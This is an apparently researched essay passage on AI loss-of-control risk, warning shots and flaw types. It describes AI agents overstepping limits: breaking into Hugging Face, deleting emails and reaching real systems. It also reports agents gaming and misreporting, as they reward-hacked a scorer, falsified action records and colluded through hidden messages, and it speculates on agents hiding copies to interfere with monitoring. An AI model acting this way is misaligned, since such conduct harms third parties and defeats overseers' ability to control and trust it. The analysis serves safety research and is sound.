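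Pinker's brain in a vat therefore poorly describes an agent with an internet connection. Such an agent still depends on people to keep its computers running, but they may do so because they do not know anything is wrong.

### What an email assistant can be allowed to do

An AI system's power depends largely on its operators' choices. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, sort these choices into three factors. The *deployment context* is the system's task and the setting in which it does it. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection. *Permissions* are the actions it is authorized to take with them. For example, a system might have access to a social media site, which is an affordance, but permission only to read posts, not publish them.

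The researchers' main example is an assistant that summarizes a user's email and replies to it. They first consider the deployment context. A mistake that would be annoying in an inbox full of newsletters and party invitations would be far more serious in one whose contents could endanger someone's life if they leaked.

Under the proposal, the assistant could use the email system, the user's calendar, the internet and the user's files. The researchers would remove internet access because the assistant does not need it to answer email. With access to all the files, it could attach a confidential document to a message, so they suggest limiting it to one folder that only the user can add files to. The calendar can show when the user is busy without showing why.

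The assistant's proposed permissions are to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments. Deleting is unnecessary because archiving clears the inbox just as well and is reversible. The user could approve each message before it goes out, and the assistant could download only safer types of file, or none. The researchers would repeat the assessment if a more capable model replaced this one or if the user began to receive more sensitive mail.

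A similar case occurred in practice within months. Summer Yue, who directs AI safety and alignment on Meta's superintelligence team, had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting. TMTPost (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 emails anyway, and that she had to rush back to her computer to stop it. Her instruction did not remove the agent's permission to delete emails. Without that permission, the emails would have survived even if the agent had misunderstood or ignored her.

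Removing a permission makes a model less powerful without making it less capable, so the method works even when nobody knows which capabilities are dangerous. Stix and colleagues recommend it for this reason. However, most restrictions also make the system less useful. For example, an assistant that can see only one folder cannot find a contract that the user forgot to put there.

### The state of vulnerability

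Stix and colleagues expect people to give up many of these restrictions over time. They call the result a *state of vulnerability*, in which a system has, or could get by itself, enough capability, resources, access and permissions to cause loss of control once something triggers it. They argue in four steps that this will happen and will probably end badly.

The first is that AI capabilities will keep improving. This is a forecast, although past improvement is well documented. Nobody knows which capabilities a system would need to cause loss of control. Stix and colleagues noted in 2025 that experts generally thought the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause it.

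Next, they argue that profit and rivalry will lead people to give these systems broader permissions in more dangerous settings, including critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. A system might also obtain access by exploiting a security hole or manipulating someone. Companies and private users already give unreliable agents considerable access, which is evidence for the early part of this argument. But the claim that operators of power grids or weapons will do the same is a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor forecast the opposite.

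In the third step, loss of control could then be triggered by either misalignment or a *pure malfunction*, an error in a system with no misaligned goal. The researchers give a harmless example in which users asked two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, about a certain very rare string of characters, and the models explained the word "distribute" instead. TMTPost describes a more damaging case. In January 2026, a developer was using Google's Antigravity to clean up project files when a space in a file path led it to the wrong target, causing an irreversible loss. Nothing in TMTPost's report suggests that the tool had a destructive goal.

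If a pure malfunction can cause loss of control, the danger would remain even if alignment were solved, or if Pinker is right to doubt that machines would want to dominate people. But a system that was only malfunctioning would not try to hide or resist repair. It could black out a region or start a military exchange before anyone could react, but people would then have a fair chance of switching it off. Pure malfunction is therefore a more plausible cause of harm that people fail to stop in time than of a permanent loss of control. Stix and colleagues count both as loss of control, in different degrees.

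Finally, they argue that a trigger will almost certainly come sooner or later. Nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, and every new model, task or permission changes the risk, so "every deployment is a roll of the dice". If the $i$-th deployment has a probability $p_i$ of causing loss of control, and the deployments are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ deployments does so is

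$$P = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each deployment carries a constant 1% risk, the cumulative risk reaches 63% after 100 deployments and keeps approaching certainty. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the cumulative risk stays below 2% however many deployments follow. A risk that never reaches zero therefore makes disaster inevitable only if people don't learn to reduce it quickly enough. Stix and colleagues give no estimate of how fast it might fall.

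The last step also moves too easily from some malfunction to a disastrous one. All complex software malfunctions, but most errors in a powerful system would be no worse than the strange answer about "distribute". The risk depends on how often an error would be large enough to cause a disaster and also get past every safeguard. The researchers call this part of their work theoretical and say they are speculating.

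Stix and colleagues give much the same practical advice as Narayanan and Kapoor, including monitoring, limited access and several layers of defense. The two groups disagree mainly about whether those defenses will last under competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business, while Stix and colleagues expect the benefits of looser control to eventually become too large to refuse.

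### Signs that power is passing to unreliable systems

Narayanan and Kapoor call the speed of adoption a key measure. The figures in their essay are from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has very probably grown since, and Anthropic alone had roughly 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. The wider economy had changed much less. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the journalist Derek Thompson that economic growth was still average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

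These numbers measure how much people use AI, which is a poor guide to how much power it has. An agent with authority to reconfigure a power grid would have far more power than a chatbot that a million people ask for recipes, yet it would barely register in statistics on working hours. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the essay's title, Narayanan divides the spread of AI into new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A system can gain power during early adoption, as soon as someone connects it to a bank account, long before organizations have adapted.

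A better measure would be how many agents can spend money, delete data or change running systems without a person's approval, and in which settings. If hospitals, banks and utilities keep withholding these permissions until a system has proved reliable, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right. If permissions grow faster than reliability, the forecast by Stix and colleagues becomes much more credible. Another useful measure would be how quickly operators can notice and stop an agent that misbehaves. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises on loss of control at an AI laboratory and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

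How operators respond to a failure may be the most informative sign. After the Flash Crash, regulators gave automated trading less freedom. If companies instead leave an agent's permissions unchanged after it has deleted data or broken into a system, they are accepting the risk to keep the benefits, as Stix and colleagues predict they will.

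## Whether flaws would give such a system away before it could do lasting harm

The fourth premise is that a system's errors neither stop it nor alert people in time. Some skeptics think instead that a flawed system would probably try something drastic before it was ready, fail where people could see it, and put everyone on guard. Researchers use the term *warning shot* for a visible failure or failed attempt that alerts people before an irreversible one happens.

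A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym has made this case in detail over three essays. The physicist thinks an AI takeover is unlikely but does not think AI is safe, and expects that failed attempts could kill a great many people.

### The case that flawed systems act too soon

Every person has mental flaws and every complex program has bugs, so anyone who expects a generally capable AI to have neither needs a good reason. Developers fix flaws that interfere with a system's intended work, but other flaws survive because that work never exposes them. Bobby Fischer, a world chess champion, believed in wild conspiracy theories, which did not harm his chess. A system built to run factories could be just as wrong about how governments behave in a crisis. It might not be able to correct itself, because it would have to use the same flawed reasoning to do so. Someone who is completely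 certain that the earth is flat, for example, responds to contrary evidence by imagining a bigger conspiracy.

Taking over the world would also involve steps that nobody can rehearse. A system would have no records from which to learn how to run a secret worldwide conspiracy, and people react unpredictably. More intelligence helps little when the necessary information is missing. For example, no amount of reasoning about a stranger's chat log will reliably produce their password on the first guess. The system would have to experiment, which can expose it.

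A cautious system might wait until it was ready, but the physicist replies that it cannot wait forever, because its makers may replace it, someone may discover its plans, or a stronger AI with different goals may arrive first. A system that valued success highly enough might act on a one-in-a-million chance. The physicist therefore distinguishes two thresholds: the capability needed to escape and attempt an attack, and the capability needed to defeat humanity, which the physicist thinks is much higher. Most dangerous systems would fall between the two, so they would attack and fail.

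Each failure would make the next attempt harder, because people would watch for the same plan, improve their security and spend more on safety research. If these defenses improved faster than AI did, no system would ever reach the second threshold. An accident involving an AI that wasn't hostile could also serve as a warning. A military drone that mistook a paintball game for combat would probably frighten the public about as much as a rebellion would. An event could also prompt a lasting response without killing millions. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades.

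### The first of a thousand attacks

To show why the first attack would come early, the physicist imagines 1,000 hostile AI systems preparing in secret. Each one estimates how many years of preparation would give it an 80% chance of victory, and attacks when that time is up. The correct answer is 10 years, and the estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 years, so most are about right. But the first attack, which warns people, comes from the system with the shortest estimate, which is the most overconfident one.

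If $n$ is the number of systems and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, the chance that none of them has attacked by year $t$ is

$$\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-10}{2}\right)\right)^{n}$$

This gives the following results:

| Number of systems | Median date of the first attack | Chance that nobody attacks before year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |
| 3 | 8.4 years | 12.5% |
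| 10 | 7.0 years | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 years | practically zero |

In a second version, companies release the systems one after another over five years, and the preparation needed falls from 10 years for the earliest to one year for the latest. The early systems are also worse at estimating. Over 10,000 simulations, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The physicist also found a version in which the AIs win, with releases spread over 50 years and a preparation time that starts at 100 years. Even a very overconfident early system is then still preparing when a later one becomes able to win quickly. When the preparation time started at 70 years, the first attack was premature again.

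The physicist warns against taking the numbers seriously, and the result depends heavily on some of the assumptions. The model assumes that the estimates are right on average. If all 1,000 systems were too cautious by seven years, the median first attack would come at 10.6 years, when the attacker would be ready. The model also assumes that a premature attack fails, but a system that attacks at year eight might still have, say, a 50% chance of winning, and three years of preparation might be enough for a lucky one. It also treats the systems' errors as independent, which is hard to defend when many of the systems are copies.

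### Why copies add less warning than they seem to

The chance of at least one visible failure grows with the number of independent systems, just as the risk of loss of control grows with the number of deployments. If each system has a 2% chance of failing early and visibly, the chance of a warning is 33% with 20 systems and 98% with 200. There are far more than 200 AI agents in the world, but counting each as an independent system would overstate the chance of a warning, because most are copies of a few models and a flaw missing from one copy is usually missing from all.

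Suppose that one model in ten fails visibly in 20% of its runs and the other nine never do. The average is still 2% per run. If 200 runs come from 200 different models, the chance of a warning is still 98%. If they come from 20 models with ten runs each, it falls to about 85%. If they all come from a single model, it is only 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the model never fails this way, however many times it is run.

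Failures can be concentrated in one model, as tests in July 2026 showed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute tested seven models, and both of Sol's actions came from one run. Mythos 5 was therefore responsible for the other nine runs, and five models took no such actions. Testers might have found nothing even in many more runs of those five, though a few runs of Mythos 5 could have been enough to reveal the problem.

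Clustering also has an advantage, because when one copy fails, its makers learn something about every other copy and can withdraw them all at once. Copies of a model with a dangerous flaw are therefore less likely to surprise people one by one. The worrying case is a model whose copies all behave well until the same circumstance triggers the flaw in all of them, because people would then have no warning before the attack.

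### Replies to the case for early warning

Some critics say that a very buggy AI would never be the one to threaten human control, because its developers would keep fixing it, and the first version that worked well enough to do anything ambitious might already be sound enough to be dangerous. The physicist answers that developers fix a system only for its own line of work, as with Fischer and his chess. KataGo, the Go program with a blind spot for large rings, is good evidence that serious flaws can survive when ordinary use does not expose them. But companies want AI systems that can plan strategy, manage large organizations, persuade people and find security holes. Training for those tasks overlaps far more with the skills of a takeover than chess does with politics, so the physicist's answer, though convincing for a specialized system, is much weaker for a general one.

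The gap between the two thresholds may also be small. Go programs took only months to go from beating some good players to being clearly better than the best. The physicist objects that most of a takeover would be less like Go than like driving a car, which AI learned slowly because rare events keep coming up. If the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal gives, and success requires tasks eight times as long as a first serious attempt does, people would have three doublings, or roughly 11 months, between that attempt and one that could succeed. If success requires tasks only twice as long, they would have less than four months. Nobody knows the real ratio, and task length may be a poor measure of what a takeover needs.

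A capable system might also know its own weaknesses. Most people who would profit from a crime do not commit it when they expect to be caught. Similarly, a system that knew it was bad at something could choose a plan that did not require it, or find an innocent reason to get training. This is a strong reply to the idea that an AI's blunders would expose it, although it requires the system to judge its own abilities well. The physicist thinks that some steps would remain a gamble however carefully the system planned, since it cannot practice them without risking discovery.

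Another critic considers what people could infer about the future from a premature attack. A weak system might attack because it expects stronger ones to appear soon and stop it. If those stronger systems will be on people's side, people were probably going to be fine anyway. If they will be hostile too, little time is left, and the warning helps only if people act at once. A warning is therefore most useful when stronger systems are still some way off and people have not yet decided how carefully to build them.

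The first attack may also be so inept that it makes people feel safer. The physicist concedes this but thinks that a series of attacks, each a little better than the last, would eventually convince everyone. That seems right if people recognize the attacks as attacks, but a series of strange malfunctions in computer logs is much easier to explain away.

The earlier calculation leaves out this possibility. If people notice half of all visible failures and act on half of those they notice, only a quarter lead to a response, and the chance that any one system produces a warning people act on falls from 2% to 0.5%. With 200 independent systems, the chance of at least one such warning falls from 98% to 63%. With 20, it falls from 33% to less than 10%. Both fractions are invented, but several incidents in 2026 give an idea of how often people miss the signs.

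### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. But agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

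The agents were trying to pass the test by cheating, a flaw known as reward hacking and a much more modest aim than taking over. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the answer to their task but had concluded, from public descriptions of the test, that the scoring program would also check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the program didn't include it, so the agents carried on for days without improving their scores.

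The physicist expects mistakes of this kind, but this one did not stop the agents. It prolonged the attack and probably made it worse. A more accurate system would have submitted its stolen answer and finished. That would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, but it might also have gone unnoticed.

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company noticed the attack with the help of its own AI tools, shut the intruder out and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 and announced its involvement the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), OpenAI learned that it was to blame when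 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

The agents had revealed their behavior several times before this. On May 12, an agent left a note for others during a training run, and by May 26 one had reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI saw both kinds of behavior in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents were so active that they knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security team repaired it and incidentally deleted the messages the agents had left for each other. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had found another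 way to communicate.

The July 4 outage is the closest thing here to the premature, clumsy failure that the physicist predicts. People noticed it within a day, but they treated it as a security fault in one service and missed that agents were working together against their restrictions. The people leading the response did not know how significant the earlier observations were. OpenAI accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the signs.

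Outsiders saw signs too. According to Fortune (2026), agents had been using a German wiki to communicate, and its moderators began deleting their pages in June. One agent then posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, so the connection was easy to see. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six groups of investigators later found more than 10 other websites that the agents had used in this way. The wiki's moderators could see odd activity on their own site but not on the others.

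### How many agents, and how independent

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior between July 7 and 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately helped each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a single internal model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

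The agents shared a model and read each other's messages, so they were far from 1,200 independent chances of a warning. One agent's idea quickly became the plan of hundreds. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because the attack was outside its task, but went ahead after another agent told it to. Still, copies of one model did not all behave alike. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, some gave ethical reasons for refusing, and a few took steps to stop others from transferring private data.

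The investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but many looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the scoring program. More than 7% of the records they examined contained false entries, though all the false entries they saw were easily spotted tests. The same methods could have misled human reviewers if the agents had aimed them at people and taken more care. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 records that OpenAI gave them and did not examine the company's safeguards or what the agents did after July 13.

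While fooling a program, the agents left messages that people could read, used recognizable names and described their plans in their written reasoning. People can reconstruct the incident mainly because the agents were careless about human observers. A more capable system with a reason to hide would probably be more careful, so its flaws might give people less warning.

### Three other cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests, where it found three similar incidents that nobody had noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between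 Anthropic and a contractor. They mostly took the real systems to be part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, they obtained passwords and a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems.

The earliest of these incidents took place in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had found all three by July 24. It could at first reach only two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. This case gives the physicist some support, because a visible failure at one company led to the discovery of hidden ones at another within days. But it also shows that an AI can break into a real organization without its maker or its victim noticing for months. It needed only well-known methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

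The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized that the targets were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The newest model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. If the pattern held, it would weaken the link between capability and danger, but the best systems would also give fewer warnings.

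Another case took months to become public. On June 18, an AI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent's developer learned of this in August and disclosed it in September.

The incident at UK AISI took place from July 25 to 28, just after OpenAI's announcement. According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, Mythos 5 tried in the most serious run to reach its target through software the target relied on, and contacted a real person who maintained an open-source project. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. It is unclear how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. OpenAI adds that the instructions did not say how the agents could use the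 internet, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause.

### How long people took to notice

The delays varied from days to months:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester recognized it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three incidents | from April | July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Access to the Medicare portal | June 18 | August | 6 to 10 weeks |
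| Break-in at Hugging Face | from July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Unauthorized actions at UK AISI | July 25–28 | probably by July 28 | up to 4 days |

The date for UK AISI is an inference. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, so the discovery probably came near the end of the activity. The delay for Hugging Face understates how long OpenAI took, because it leaves out the signs from late May onward. Counting from May 26, OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

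UK AISI, which ran its tests a few days after OpenAI's announcement, had the shortest delay in detection. That may be the best evidence that warnings improve detection, though UK AISI also had far fewer runs to watch than either company. The longest delay was in tests that everyone involved believed were sealed off, so they had little reason to look.

A delay is more dangerous the faster the harm develops. At Hugging Face, the agents went from one part of the system to several clusters of computers within about two days. Nine days was soon enough because companies can repair that kind of harm by replacing passwords and rebuilding servers. The same delay would have been far too long if the agents had been sabotaging a power grid. But even 16 weeks may be short compared with a takeover that requires years of quiet preparation, as in the physicist's model. The fourth premise is therefore most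 plausible for sudden harms and for systems that can hide, and least plausible when a careless system follows a slow plan.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It had similar monitors before the incident but was not running them on these tests. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it deserves skepticism because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

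### The pauses that followed

People did act once they understood what had happened. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It withdrew the internal model that had led the attack, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. It also changed who can stop a test, and staff must now pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have made it harder to decide to continue on June 27, if the alert had counted as severe.

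Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it first saw signs of a problem. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public record of AI incidents, adds that the company temporarily halted some training and reorganized its security.

These responses, which came without any deaths, support the physicist's claim that failures lead to better defenses. But the companies had strong reasons to act that might be missing another time. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, law enforcement was involved, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August. But Anthropic disclosed incidents that the victims had not noticed, so public pressure does not fully explain the companies' responses.

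The pauses were also temporary. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after its agents had probed US government websites, and the company then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By November it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra. The physicist finds it absurd to suppose that people would survive several takeover attempts and then go on as before. But companies largely did go on after incidents that did only repairable damage, with better monitoring and a delay of weeks or months. That may be a reasonable response to the harm so far, but it would not be enough if the next models improved faster than the monitoring.

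### What a better system would hide

All these cases are failures that somebody eventually found, so they cannot show how many went unnoticed. Anthropic's review is the most useful evidence on this point because the company searched old records instead of waiting for complaints. It found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, which is a very low rate, but nobody had been aware of any of them. Similar searches by companies that have not yet looked would be better evidence of how many warnings are missed than another high-profile break-in.

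The agents in these incidents were also trying to complete a test, not preparing to take control from people, so we cannot infer from the incidents whether a system seeking control would act too early. The incidents do show that today's agents can work together, persist for days and cross boundaries that some of them recognized. An attempt at takeover would need a longer plan and more secrecy, and both would give the system more opportunities to make mistakes.

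One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack fears that there may not be another warning this clear. The investigator thinks agents might within months be able to hide copies of themselves inside an AI company, where they could interfere with monitoring and influence later models. This forecast is speculative, but it shows the weakest point in the case for early warning, which is that the physicist's model depends on the first attack being visible. A hidden copy inside a company could fail many times without anyone noticing, and it might learn from each failure.

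The evidence therefore makes the fourth premise less likely for systems like those of 2026, whose errors led people to discover them and shut them down before they did lasting harm. It is much less reassuring about a system that is better at judging its own limits and has a reason to deceive the people watching it. People would have to search for such a system's failures deliberately, as Anthropic did with its old records, because the system would be unlikely to reveal itself through something as obvious as knocking out a server.

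## How bias-type flaws differ from goal-level flaws

Most flaws would never turn a system against the people in charge of it, but the fifth premise requires only one flaw that does, or one that causes harm people cannot stop. Goal-level flaws are much more likely than bias-type flaws to do either. The two types are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest, partly because one type can cause the other.

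### Four ways for a delivery robot to fail

A delivery robot that cannot climb stairs under any conditions shows plain incapacity. A robot that drives well all summer but slides into hedges in the first snow fails because of unfamiliar input, since its skill does not carry over to new conditions. A robot that delivers everywhere but is regularly an hour late in one district, because its maps of that district are poor, has a bias-type flaw. ("Bias" here means a skew in how a system treats different cases, not statistical bias.) A robot has a goal-level flaw if it drives quickly and safely to the nearest doorstep and drops every parcel there because its training counted a delivery as complete once the parcel left the robot.

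Someone is missing a parcel in all four cases, so the outcome alone does not identify the flaw. Looking at what the robot still does well helps to identify it. The robot in snow does nothing well. The robot with poor maps does the intended job well in most districts, and the robot with the wrong goal does the wrong job well everywhere.

The difference affects how a flaw can be repaired. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring those results. Better predictions would probably make the system less clumsy in new conditions, but if its scoring is skewed, they help it plan more competently toward the wrong outcome.

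The two kinds of flaw typically differ on five points, though most of these have exceptions:

| | Bias-type flaw | Goal-level flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | How the system judges or treats some cases | What the system works toward |
| Effect of more capability | Often less skew, unless the training target is itself skewed | Often more harm |
| Resistance to correction | None | Possible, if the system can foresee a correction and act against it |
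| How tests reveal it | Testers compare many cases that differ in one respect | Testers create situations where the intended goal and the actual one lead to different actions |
| Usual repair | Better data or a better target | More varied training, or a score that is harder to cheat |

### A biased algorithm in health care

Many American health systems run programs that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. The program automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

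At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

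The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of need. It did not use race as an input. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. A more capable program would not have solved the problem, because even a perfect prediction of cost would have underrated how sick Black patients were.

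Human review only slightly increased the share of Black patients among those who enrolled, to 19.2%, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The repair was simpler. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. By their measure, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

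By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The flaw could therefore harm millions of people, some seriously, but it did not threaten human control, because the manufacturer could change the software at any time and the software did nothing to prevent this. The patients could not change it, and most would not have known that the score existed.

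This case is close to the boundary because the software competently predicted something other than what the program needed. The flaw is still better classed as bias-type, because the software identified sick patients reasonably well, though with a skew against one group, and it only produced scores. If an agent that scheduled appointments had low cost as its target, it could reach that target by making appointments hard to get, which would be a goal-level flaw.

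### Language models that screen job applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models for racial bias in hiring. They wrote pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model acted as a hiring manager for real entry-level job postings and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

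GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396, it favored the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times, which gives a gap of

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024}\approx 2.12\%$$

An employer could not see this flaw in any single decision and might not notice it in a hundred. But if a screener with the same gap handled ten million applications from Black candidates, about 212,000 fewer would lead to an interview than if the candidates had White-sounding names.

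Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. OpenAI's models favored White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, then showed no clear gap in 2026. Gao and colleagues think the likely cause is changes in the training that follows the first stage of learning from text. If so, companies can shift this type of bias a great deal, although some apparently shifted it too far.

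The result does not show that current models hire fairly. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of the job posting and tested six models that anyone can download. Postings that stressed assertive traits lowered the scores of female candidates, and coded hints about who was unwelcome lowered the scores of non-White candidates by much more. The effect came mainly from explicit labels of a candidate's group. Real applications often lack such labels, so a test that uses names may be closer to practice. Still, an audit with one fixed prompt can miss a bias that appears when the wording changes.

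According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software almost all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated. Whatever the outcome, this is an ordinary dispute in which a court can order a company to change its product.

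### Skill that carries over and a goal that does not

The standard example of a goal-level flaw comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and it learned to play well.

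The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided monsters and crossed obstacles on levels it had never seen, but it generally ignored the coin, its intended goal, and ran to the right-hand end. In training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same points, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. To define it, they compare two explanations of a recorded run $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions. On one explanation, an agent was pursuing some goal. On the other, a "device" was following a fixed pattern without pursuing anything. If $R$ is a possible goal, $d$ a possible device, and $\eta$ the probability that each has before anyone looks at the run, the probabilities of the run are

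$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward in the new conditions but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$, meaning that pursuit of some goal explains its behavior better than no goal does. A robot sliding around in the snow would fail the second requirement. The definition is clear but hard to apply, because somebody has to decide beforehand which goals and devices are plausible. The paper calculates the two quantities only for a small grid world.

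The flaw can also be hard to detect from a score. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that a baseline agent got the randomly placed coin 55.5% of the time, so coins must often lie on or near the route. The normally trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, which could just mean that it was better at staying alive. Someone who saw only its success rate of about 59% might have concluded that it was pursuing the coin but was not very good at getting it.

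The flaw was easy to fix once the researchers knew what to vary. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the flaw and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a real task, nobody has a list of all the features that happen to coincide with success during training.

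Another of Langosco's experiments suggests more about control. An agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had learned to value keys for themselves rather than as a means of opening chests. Money and computer access are means to many ends, so a system that overvalued them in the same way would be more worrying than one that ran past coins.

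Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a failure of skill, because a capable agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. They write that incompetence carries only the risk of accidents. Accidents can be terrible too, but an incompetent system does not work around the obstacles people put in its way. The game agents had wrong goals but did not resist correction, because they had no means of affecting their own training and probably no representation of it. A system with a wrong goal can resist correction only if it can also foresee the correction and do something about it.

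### Reward hacking

CoinRun rewarded the agent for exactly what the researchers wanted, but the agent still learned something else. In reward hacking, by contrast, the score doesn't fully capture the intended result, and the system exploits this to score higher instead of producing that result, as when a coding agent alters the tests its program has to pass.

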